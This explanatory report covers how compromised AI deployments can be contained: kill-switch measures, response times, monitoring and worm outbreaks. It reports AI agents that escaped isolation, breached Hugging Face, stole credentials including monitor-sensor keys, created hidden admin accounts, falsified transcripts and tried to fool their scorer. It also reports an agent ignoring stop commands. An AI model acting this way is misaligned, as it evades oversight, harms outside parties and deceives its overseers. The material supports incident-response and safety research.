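# Practical limits of physically containing a compromised AI deployment

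## What containment must stop, and which switches exist

A compromised AI deployment is a running AI system that its operators no longer fully control. Attackers may have taken it over, thieves may have copied the model and started it elsewhere, or the system may be acting against its instructions. Containment means stopping such a system from acting or spreading further. The measures range from revoking a single password to disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid, and no single body controls them all.

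The idea is popularly called an "AI kill switch". Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* in September 2026 that a bipartisan bill in the US Congress would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that such a switch for AI is still more of an aspiration.

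### What a deployment consists of

An AI model is physically a file of weights, the numbers learned in training, stored on disks like any other data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. To run the model, an operator loads this file into the memory of accelerator chips, processors that perform many multiplications at once. Running a model to produce outputs is called inference. The chips sit in servers, which are housed in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network lines. Most data centres also have backup batteries and generators that keep the machines going when grid electricity fails.

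A model alone only produces outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, so that it can act over many steps. To act on other computers, it needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access).

Intervening at each of these parts has a different effect. Isolation cuts the network connections of a machine, an organisation or a region but leaves the power on, so the chips keep computing without being able to reach anything outside. Cutting the power stops the computing, but the weights stay on disk and the model will run again when the power returns. Revoking credentials blocks access to particular systems but leaves the model running.

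The hardware also affects how hard a system is to find. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a given system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

### How operators lose control

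In a hijacking, attackers use stolen credentials or a software flaw to give an agent their own instructions or take over the servers it runs on. The operator still has the machines and can usually turn them off, unless the attackers also have the administrators' passwords.

Theft of the weights is worse for the defender. The thief needs only the file and enough hardware to run the model, so the developer can't stop the stolen copy even by revoking every password it issued and shutting down every server it owns.

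A system can also act against its operators without an attacker. Fortune (2026) described how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. She had told it not to act without her approval, and it ignored repeated instructions to stop until she did the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. The model could disregard her typed commands because they had to pass through it, but the shutdown bypassed the model. The Office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman, points to larger, later cases in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and Anthropic then found three incidents in its own security tests. In those three, a vendor had mistakenly given Claude models internet access, and the models entered the systems of three outside companies without authorisation.

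Definitions of AI loss of control differ. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues adopt this wording and distinguish loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary breakdowns, because in both of those cases someone can order the system's owner to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which the system must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

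*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a grading that covers both. Under it, an incident is a deviation if it does little harm and people can easily interrupt it, bounded loss of control if the harm is severe but still easy to interrupt, and strict loss of control if the harm is severe and hard to interrupt. The incident with Yue's emails was a deviation. RAND's definition is more useful for planning a response because it applies while there is still something to switch off.

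### Containment, eradication and recovery

The standard computer security terms for the stages of responding to an intrusion also apply to AI. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication removes whatever would let the problem return, such as malicious software, breached accounts and unrepaired flaws. For an AI deployment, eradication also has to cover every remaining copy of the model outside its operators' control. Recovery restores normal service. When the institute issued the previous edition in 2012, responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and after an intrusion by highly skilled attackers, the victim may have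 to replace the hardware.

The *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote for federal departments, show how much judgement the first stage takes. Responders isolate the affected machines, block connections, change administrators' passwords and replace keys. They should also copy the machines' memory for evidence, which is a reason not to cut the power first, because that would erase it. CISA warns that intruders often keep several hidden ways in, and some watch the defenders and change their methods once they notice a response. Acting on the first sign of trouble may therefore block one way in and alert an intruder who has others, but waiting for the full picture leaves the intruder inside for longer. After a careless eradication, intruders can also return to areas that were already clean, in which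 case the responders contain the activity again and go back to the analysis.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the same sequence to AI systems at a much larger scale. Containment there targets the infrastructure a system needs to operate: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. The system may survive this stage, as long as it can no longer act freely. Threat neutralization, which corresponds to eradication, has to come before anyone lifts the measures. Otherwise the situation returns to where it stood before containment, because the same weights, accounts and flaws are still there when the network or the power comes back.

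Gruetzemacher illustrates this with an agent that splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the model. He concedes that such a system would run very slowly, and it would first need credentials for a great many devices. An agent could also return in a more ordinary way, because an operator who restores servers from last week's backup may also restore the agent's scheduled tasks and accounts.

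His other main distinction is between accidental and adversarial cases. In an accidental case, automated systems interact too fast or depend on one another too tightly, and the trouble ends when someone breaks the connection. Circuit breakers suit these cases. They are automatic measures that engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. If a breaker fails, the default should be disconnection. In an adversarial case, a system works against the response and adapts to it. Gruetzemacher recommends responding to these cases with deliberate steps of rising severity, each separately authorised and kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. An automatic reset would let the system try again at a time it could predict.

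This approach depends on responders knowing which case they face, and in the first hours they often will not. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and lists the lack of guidance on telling the cases apart as a limitation. Keeping every measure in place until someone has verified the result is the safer default, though it makes false alarms more disruptive.

### The ladder of measures

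Colgan and colleagues sort the available measures into six levels, ordered roughly by cost and imprecision. They write about the United States, but little in the order depends on American law.

| Rung | Measure | Who holds the switch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
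| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, credential revocation | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Model shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Facility shutdown | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, data centre landlords | Many private parties must act, one missed path defeats the effort, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
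| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Monitoring stops nothing by itself, but nobody will use the other rungs without it. Cutting grid power is the top rung, but Colgan and colleagues rate it as a weak backstop. They expect the realistic way to force a shutdown to be through the courts.

They test the ladder on an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, a building whose owner rents space to many tenants. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extort payments labelled as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so there is no complete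 list of credentials to revoke. The developer cannot shut it down because the licence covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. The firm notices nothing because the agent sends it false logs. The first three rungs are therefore unavailable, and the next switch belongs to the data centre's owner.

Colgan and colleagues' main argument about the ladder is that the failures in this story have a common cause. They say the upper rungs fail when the developer is unwilling or unable to act, when the system has turned the credentials and monitoring against their owners, or when people cannot agree in time that control is lost. A capable adversary can cause all of these failures together by deceiving or coercing the people in charge and falsifying what they see, whereas independent accidents would be very unlikely to coincide. The strength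 of this argument depends on how capable the system is. Human intruders already use some of these tactics, so CISA tells agencies to keep their defensive systems separate from the rest of the network and to warn the users of compromised machines by telephone instead of email.

The ladder also rests on the stated assumption that the agent cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else. If it can move to new machines faster than people can find it and order a shutdown, the shutdown is unlikely to work.

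Measures on the same rung can differ in how much they disrupt. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note that every level of intervention has narrow and broad versions. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. For someone misusing a commercial model through its normal interface, blocking the account or the address may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures together, which takes more coordination. Gruetzemacher's severity classes also separate disruption from rung. His lowest class covers any measure that affects no more than one facility, so it would include even cutting a single data centre off from the grid, the last rung at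 Brown. His middle class covers wider restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and his highest covers shutting down critical infrastructure on a scale that could affect billions of people.

Broad measures cause more collateral harm to people and services that had no part in the incident. So do precautionary shutdowns, in which an organisation turns off systems that show no sign of compromise to keep an attack from reaching them. Narrow measures avoid most of this harm, but they require knowing exactly where the compromised system is running and which accounts it holds. A defender without that knowledge has to either disable too little to contain the system or disable more than necessary.

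### Response time

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a cutoff switch at the local level is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Doing the same worldwide he called almost impossible. Even in the local case, though, unplugging the cable is one step of four:

response time = detection + decision + execution + verification

Detection runs from the first harmful act until someone recognises it, and CISA describes accurate detection and assessment as often the hardest part of responding to an incident. Decision lasts until someone with the authority to act gives the order. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and Vermeer writes that competitive and operational costs discourage companies from using a switch even when they have one. Execution means revoking access,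 disconnecting the system or powering it down, and verification means confirming that this worked.

In an invented example, a company's agent books appointments for medical clinics. At 22:00 on Monday it starts copying patient records to an outside server. An engineer notices the unusual traffic 34 hours later, at 08:00 on Wednesday. Because the clinics depend on the agent, she needs her managers' approval to stop it, which takes another 7 hours, until 15:00. Revoking the agent's credentials and stopping its servers takes 10 minutes. On Thursday morning the team finds a second login to the patient database. The agent had created it, and a script on the outside server is still using it. They delete the login and keep watching until 15:10 on Friday, when they are satisfied that the copying has ended. Verification has taken 48 hours and the whole response 89 hours and 10 minutes. The 10 minutes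 of execution are about 0.2% of that total.

An instant off switch would have saved this company 10 minutes, and an alarm that caught the traffic within an hour would have saved it 33 hours. Organisations can also decide faster. Nelson and colleagues suggest settling the criteria for containment in advance, letting security software carry out some measures automatically, and authorising internet and cloud providers to act on an organisation's behalf in certain types of incident. However, automatic measures also act on false alarms, which does little harm when they cut off a single laptop but much more when they shut down a booking system that many clinics rely on. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns because of the harm a false positive would cause.

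## Stopping a model at its developer: OpenAI in July 2026

Shutting down a model should be easiest for a developer that runs the model on servers and networks under its own control, because nobody outside the company has to agree. OpenAI was in this position in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. After the agents regained access to the internet, more than eleven days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Shutting down the last related model took another ten days.

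### The incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the tests in a closed environment but without some of the safeguards of its commercial products, to measure everything the models could do. The agents got past their isolation, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems, where they collected passwords and keys and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, had a smaller part.

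OpenAI later let in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had discovered a shared message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and roughly 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

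Many of these agents had tasks with no proper solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents came to steal the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

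The message board made the agents harder to stop than separate programs would have been. When one agent's run ended, its discoveries stayed on the board for the others. Some agents also set up automatic triggers that sent information back to the board after their runs ended. Stopping a single agent therefore achieved little while the board existed and new agents kept arriving.

### Warnings before the breach

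OpenAI had several chances to act before Hugging Face was harmed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the later incidents did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary posted alongside its technical report, lists this as one of the weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs of trouble.

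On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which one computer probes others to see what services they offer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. Artifactory was an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. A likely factor is that the test asked models to hack, so hostile-looking traffic may have seemed normal. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and they kept using it for another week.

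The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and the resulting outage, which began late on 4 July, brought responders back. At 19:50 on 5 July (all times here are UTC), responders opened a security incident after finding signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, saved its storage for analysis and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July, 5 hours and 26 minutes after they opened the incident.

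The responders acted quickly but addressed the wrong problem. They blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, removed a shared credential and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. They did not change the models, and the tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. By 16:01 that day they had begun a new message board.

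In incident-response terms, OpenAI had contained a service without eradicating the cause, part of which was in the model's weights. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first board and the unintended internet access existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. Wiping a server deletes the messages stored on it but doesn't change what the model has learned, so an operator who restarts the same model on a clean server should expect it to look for another way out. These agents were being tested on their ability to find flaws, and repairing the one they used last time helps only if they can't find another.

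### From the breach to the shutdown

The agents obtained the first confirmed internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and ran their first commands on one at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers that work as a unit).

OpenAI did not end the attack. Activity dropped sharply around the start of 12 July because a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers could not establish why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public statement on 16 July and wrote to the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. Forlini (2026)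 reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were responsible.

By then agents were at work on OpenAI's own research systems. At 12:03 on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the hours between, the agents kept gaining access:

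| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server outside their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't describe any use of these credentials, but they might have let an agent hide its next steps from the people trying to stop it, as in Colgan and colleagues' invented case.

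In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (small groups of containers that run together) the agents had created. They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as message boards and deleted 22 administrator accounts. The same day they blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere in the company and at first denied all outbound network traffic from the research environment's workloads.

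Deleting the accounts would not have been enough, because anyone with the key that Artifactory uses to sign its administrator credentials could replace them. Agents had stolen that key on 13 July and left it where others could read it. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found it and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI therefore also began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

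Shutting down the models themselves took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference for the research model behind the attack and for models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family that staff had since found. A checkpoint is a version of a model's weights saved during training, and a developer may accumulate many. Nobody had noticed this one earlier, probably because it had little traffic. The report of 23 July was therefore premature, even though everyone involved worked for the same company and had good reason to be thorough.

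### How long each stage took

OpenAI gives exact times for some events and only dates for others, so the later intervals are approximate.

| Stage | From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agents regain internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| Decision | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Execution | 19 July, 17:37 | Training and inference stopped, 25 July | 5 to 6 days |
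| Verification | 25 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | About 4 days |

The whole response took about three weeks. Detection took slightly more than half of that time, the decision about 1%, and execution roughly a quarter. Execution took far longer than the ten minutes in the invented case of the clinics' booking agent because OpenAI had to deal with many runs, accounts, services and saved models. The most urgent part went faster. By 00:55 on 20 July, 7 hours and 18 minutes after the first stop order, responders had deleted the administrator account that an agent had created the previous afternoon.

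These figures depend on where detection begins and ends. The table starts with the return to the internet because the agents then regained a route to outside systems. Detection took 8 days and 7 hours if counted from the first confirmed data taken from Hugging Face. The responders on 27 June had already seen agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. If that counts as detection, OpenAI took 22 days to decide to stop the runs for good, which makes the decision the longest stage by far. Counted from the late-May observations, the decision would have taken more than seven weeks. A better sensor would not have shortened this period, because OpenAI already had the information and nobody treated it as a reason to halt the tests.

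Falsified transcripts also made verification harder. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases they saw were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not the staff. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, an investigator who relies only on an agent's own transcript may certify a shutdown or a clean system too early. Hugging Face's investigators could partly address this problem by comparing the commands in the agents' logs with records from their own platform.

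### The response at Hugging Face

Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who or what was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to pick out the signals in its security data that deserve attention, and a combination of these signals revealed the compromise. The last action its investigators recovered took place at 14:14 on 13 July, 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first confirmed theft of data.

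The disclosure does not give the hour of the first alarm, so it is unclear how much of this time was spent on detection and how much on the decision. Most of this time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert reached people too slowly.

A victim can usually act without knowing the source of an attack, because it only has to secure its own systems. Hugging Face repaired the flaws the agents had used to enter, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell leftover test code from real malware. Later investigation found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all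 apparently connected with the benchmark.

A victim cannot stop the attacker. After losing access to Hugging Face, agents continued to operate on OpenAI's systems for another six days. The two companies had been in touch since 17 July and each held part of the evidence, but OpenAI was asking about its own data and did not yet suspect its own agents. They made the connection only on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service and asked Hugging Face about them. During its own response, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. A routine way for victims to send technical traces to AI developers might have shortened the search by several days.

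Hugging Face also ran into an unforeseen obstacle when it tried to reconstruct the attack. Its staff wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first tried leading commercial models. The providers' filters, which could not distinguish incident responders from attackers, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

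Hugging Face does not see this as an argument against safety filters on commercial models. It advises other defenders to choose a model that they can run themselves and test it before they need it. Providers can also approve defenders in advance, as OpenAI (2026) did when it admitted Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for cybersecurity work after the incident. This saves time only if the approval is in place before an attack, and the defender still depends on an outside company that may be dealing with the same emergency.

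### Why a production model would differ

OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or on the functioning and availability of its products. The main research model had no customers, and only a few employees used it. Stopping it set back OpenAI's own research. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

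The same order applied to a production model would also interrupt everyone who relies on it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack while customers were using the same model elsewhere. OpenAI stopped the tests but did not withdraw the product, arguing that the commercial version runs with safeguards that the test version lacked. When OpenAI repeated the tests with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell in some cases by a factor of more than 100. A separate system that reviews an agent's risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

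These results make it less likely that the commercial version would start a similar attack, but they provide little evidence about how OpenAI would stop one. If the cause were something the model had learned, blocking an account would not help, because every running copy would share it. OpenAI would then have to choose between withdrawing the model from everyone and relying on its filters. It needed five and a half hours to begin stopping a test that no customer depended on. Withdrawing a commercial model would be more expensive, so OpenAI seems unlikely to make that decision any faster.

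The July response also relied on OpenAI being able to find the models. The bills that followed the incident would make the ability to shut a model down compulsory, but that ability is of limited use without a complete list of where the model is running. OpenAI had no such list for its own research systems, and no developer could compile one for a model whose weights had been stolen or openly released.

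### OpenAI's new shutdown rules

OpenAI's revised procedures centre on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down while it works. The company now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring for all inference with tools as well.

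When the monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If staff cannot confirm that the alert is false within 30 minutes of the page, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time, and in the long term it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe cases. Another tool would find and halt every run of a given type, agent or test across the company, which could have shortened the days OpenAI spent carrying out the stop in July.

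The most important change is that uncertainty alone is now a reason to pause tests. On 27 June the tests continued because staff saw no need to stop them. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under the new rule they should have halted the run, provided the alert counted as severe enough. In August OpenAI was still working out which behaviours belong to which level of severity.

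If the same limits had applied on 19 July, a pause would have come by 13:03, which was 100 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that OpenAI would treat an alert from its security tool like one from the new monitor, and that the pause command worked and the agents had no chance to interfere with it.

An hour is still a long time for agents that act this quickly. In one exchange during the attack, an agent held back because it doubted that it had permission. Another agent posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. Automatic termination could keep up with this pace, and its drawbacks are small in an internal test, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and frustrates a researcher. Gruetzemacher's objection to automatic triggers would start to apply if OpenAI extended autonomous shutdown from tests to customer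 products.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first data theft at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. If staff had then taken 30 minutes to assess it, the pause would have begun more than four hours before an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the board.

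The basic finding is credible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, and some of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised before going ahead. A monitor reading this text would have had plenty to flag. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations. The July failure was therefore largely a gap in monitoring coverage, which a company can fix with a rule about where monitors must run.

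The estimate is weaker as a forecast of the next incident. While investigating, OpenAI tuned its monitoring to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. It does not say whether the monitor behind the estimate includes these improvements. If so, the monitor was tested on behaviour it had been tuned to recognise, and a fairer test would use incidents its developers had never seen. Wijk and colleagues could not settle this because their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response.

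OpenAI also does not give a false alarm rate, which matters because the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one agent in a thousand, a test with 30,000 agents would produce 30 false pages, and staff would have to disprove each one within half an hour or pause the work. Responders who receive many false pages may start to dismiss them, or the company may raise the alert threshold so far that the monitor misses real cases.

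The method also requires models to reason in readable text and not disguise their reasoning. The July agents put great effort into falsifying records of their actions but made no apparent attempt to alter their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not look at it. Wijk and colleagues are unsure where this assumption came from. A model that expected someone to read its reasoning might write less of it down, leaving the same monitor less to examine.

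A test on old transcripts also cannot measure how people respond to an alert. On 27 June staff received an alert, investigated it, identified the agents' message board and let the run continue. OpenAI could test this step with unannounced drills, sending a simulated severe alert at night and timing how long responders take to pause a real evaluation.

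## How fast organisations have cut their own networks during attacks

Hugging Face could not stop the agents that had broken into its systems, so it shut them out. Companies have done the same to human intruders and self-spreading programs for decades, and those incidents provide a longer record of response times than the AI incidents of 2026.

### How isolation works

Pulling out a network cable, or switching off the port it plugs into, works against any software, but someone has to know which machine to disconnect and be able to reach it. Security software can do much the same remotely by making a laptop refuse every connection except the one to the security team. Intruders with administrator rights often try to disable this software first.

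A firewall compares network traffic with a list of rules and blocks whatever they forbid. Responders can add a rule that blocks one outside address, one kind of traffic or all traffic. Blocking known hostile addresses disrupts very little but misses any address that nobody has listed. Blocking everything except a few approved destinations stops traffic to those unlisted addresses too, but it usually breaks some service that people had forgotten about.

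Organisations prepare to use firewalls in this way by segmenting their networks. Engineers divide a network into zones with a firewall between them, so that a computer in the accounts department, for example, cannot reach the shop tills. In an attack, responders can close off one zone while the others keep working. Building the zones can take years, because the engineers first have to find out which systems depend on one another, so the work has to start before an attack.

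Responders can also disable accounts and revoke credentials, but both measures take effect with a delay. Many services issue a signed token when a user logs in, then check only its signature and expiry time, because checking every request with the central login system would be slow. In a Windows network, these tokens last ten hours by default. If an intruder logs in at 13:00 and an administrator disables the account at 14:00, the intruder may be able to keep using servers they had already accessed until 23:00. Replacing the key that signs the tokens ends this access immediately, but it also logs out everyone else.

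Defenders can revoke only the credentials they know about. Organisations accumulate accounts for nightly backups, keys pasted into scripts and tokens that contractors made years ago. Intruders also add their own, as the agents at OpenAI did when they created administrator accounts. Cutting the network connection first gives defenders time, because an outside intruder cannot then use any of these credentials.

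Isolation also takes tools away from responders. Email, office phones, monitoring consoles and programs for managing servers remotely usually depend on the same network, and staff working from home lose access when someone blocks remote logins. Some organisations therefore keep a separate network for administrators and a paper list of phone numbers.

### The race against a spreading program

Suppose that a program which copies itself between computers starts on N0 machines, and that the number of infected machines doubles every d minutes. After t minutes the number is:

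N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

If an infection starts on one machine and the organisation isolates its network two hours later, the number of infected machines depends on the doubling time. If the number doubles every hour, it doubles twice and reaches 4. If it doubles every ten minutes, it doubles 12 times and reaches 4,096. If it doubles every ten seconds, it would double 720 times and reach a number 217 digits long, far more than all the computers in the world.

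Growth slows before that because the program runs out of machines it can infect. If it picks its targets at random, more and more of its attempts hit machines that it already holds. For a pool of P vulnerable machines, the formula becomes:

N(t) = P / (1 + (P/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

The table uses a pool of 75,000 machines.

| Doubling time | Infected after two hours, no limit | Infected after two hours, pool of 75,000 | Time to infect half the pool |
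|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 4 | 16 hours 12 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 4,096 | About 3,900 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 5.5 × 10^216 | 75,000 | 2 minutes 42 seconds |

Responding an hour sooner would leave 2 infected machines instead of 4 in the slowest case and 64 instead of about 3,900 in the middle one. It would make no difference in the fastest case, because the program would have infected the whole pool in the first few minutes. Faster human response therefore helps most against attacks that double in size over minutes.

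SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that spreads without anyone's help), came very close to the fastest case. It began infecting computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The researchers' announcement to network operators, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (NANOG, 2003), put the number of victims at 75,000 or more.

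With that pool and doubling time, the formula gives 2 minutes and 45 seconds for the worm to reach 90% of the machines. Slammer took longer because its own traffic clogged the network. About three minutes after its release, it was probing more than 55 million addresses a second, and many connections could carry no more traffic.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, judged human response ineffective against a worm this fast. Network operators could block it with a single rule, because all its traffic used the same port, but by the time they did, it had reached nearly every machine it could infect. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, and machines that had it, or whose firewalls already blocked the port, escaped infection. Slammer carried no destructive code and did its damage by overloading networks and database servers. If it had been written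 to erase disks, it could have erased most of them before anyone could respond.

### Maersk in 2017

NotPetya, a worm that made infected computers unusable, struck the shipping company Maersk on 27 June 2017. It spread through a flaw in Windows and with passwords it read from the memory of infected machines, so it could also take over computers where the flaw had been fixed.

Accounts differ on how long the shutdown took. A Wired article reprinted by ISSP, a Ukrainian security firm, describes staff running down corridors within half an hour, telling colleagues to switch off their computers, and technicians unplugging machines in the middle of meetings. It reports that disconnecting the global network took more than two hours. Adam Banks, then in charge of the company's information security, recalled it taking six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. The shorter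 figure may cover only the main network links, and the longer one the whole process across 16,500 servers and 65,000 user devices.

The shutdown took two hours or more, which was too long. Deloitte, which helped with the rebuilding, puts the number of infected PCs at more than 60,000 in *Delivering sustainable transformation*. If that is right, and if Banks was counting the same kind of machine, the shutdown saved fewer than 5,000 of 65,000. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports a lower figure from Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who said the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications. That would mean up to 20,000 devices escaped.

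Snabe said this work took ten days, while Deloitte says Maersk took five weeks to rebuild all its technology. The two figures probably refer to different end points. According to CIO Dive, Snabe also said that Maersk's volume fell by 20% while its staff worked without computers. Estimates of the loss range from $250 million to $300 million.

Disconnecting the network also disabled the desk phones. The malware had locked the key-card gates, so employees climbed over them to pass on the warning. Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper and sent a few security analysts to a nearby café. Maersk also lost nearly every copy of the directory that records which users may access what, and without it no one could restore normal logins. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline before the worm arrived.

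### Co-op and Marks and Spencer in 2025

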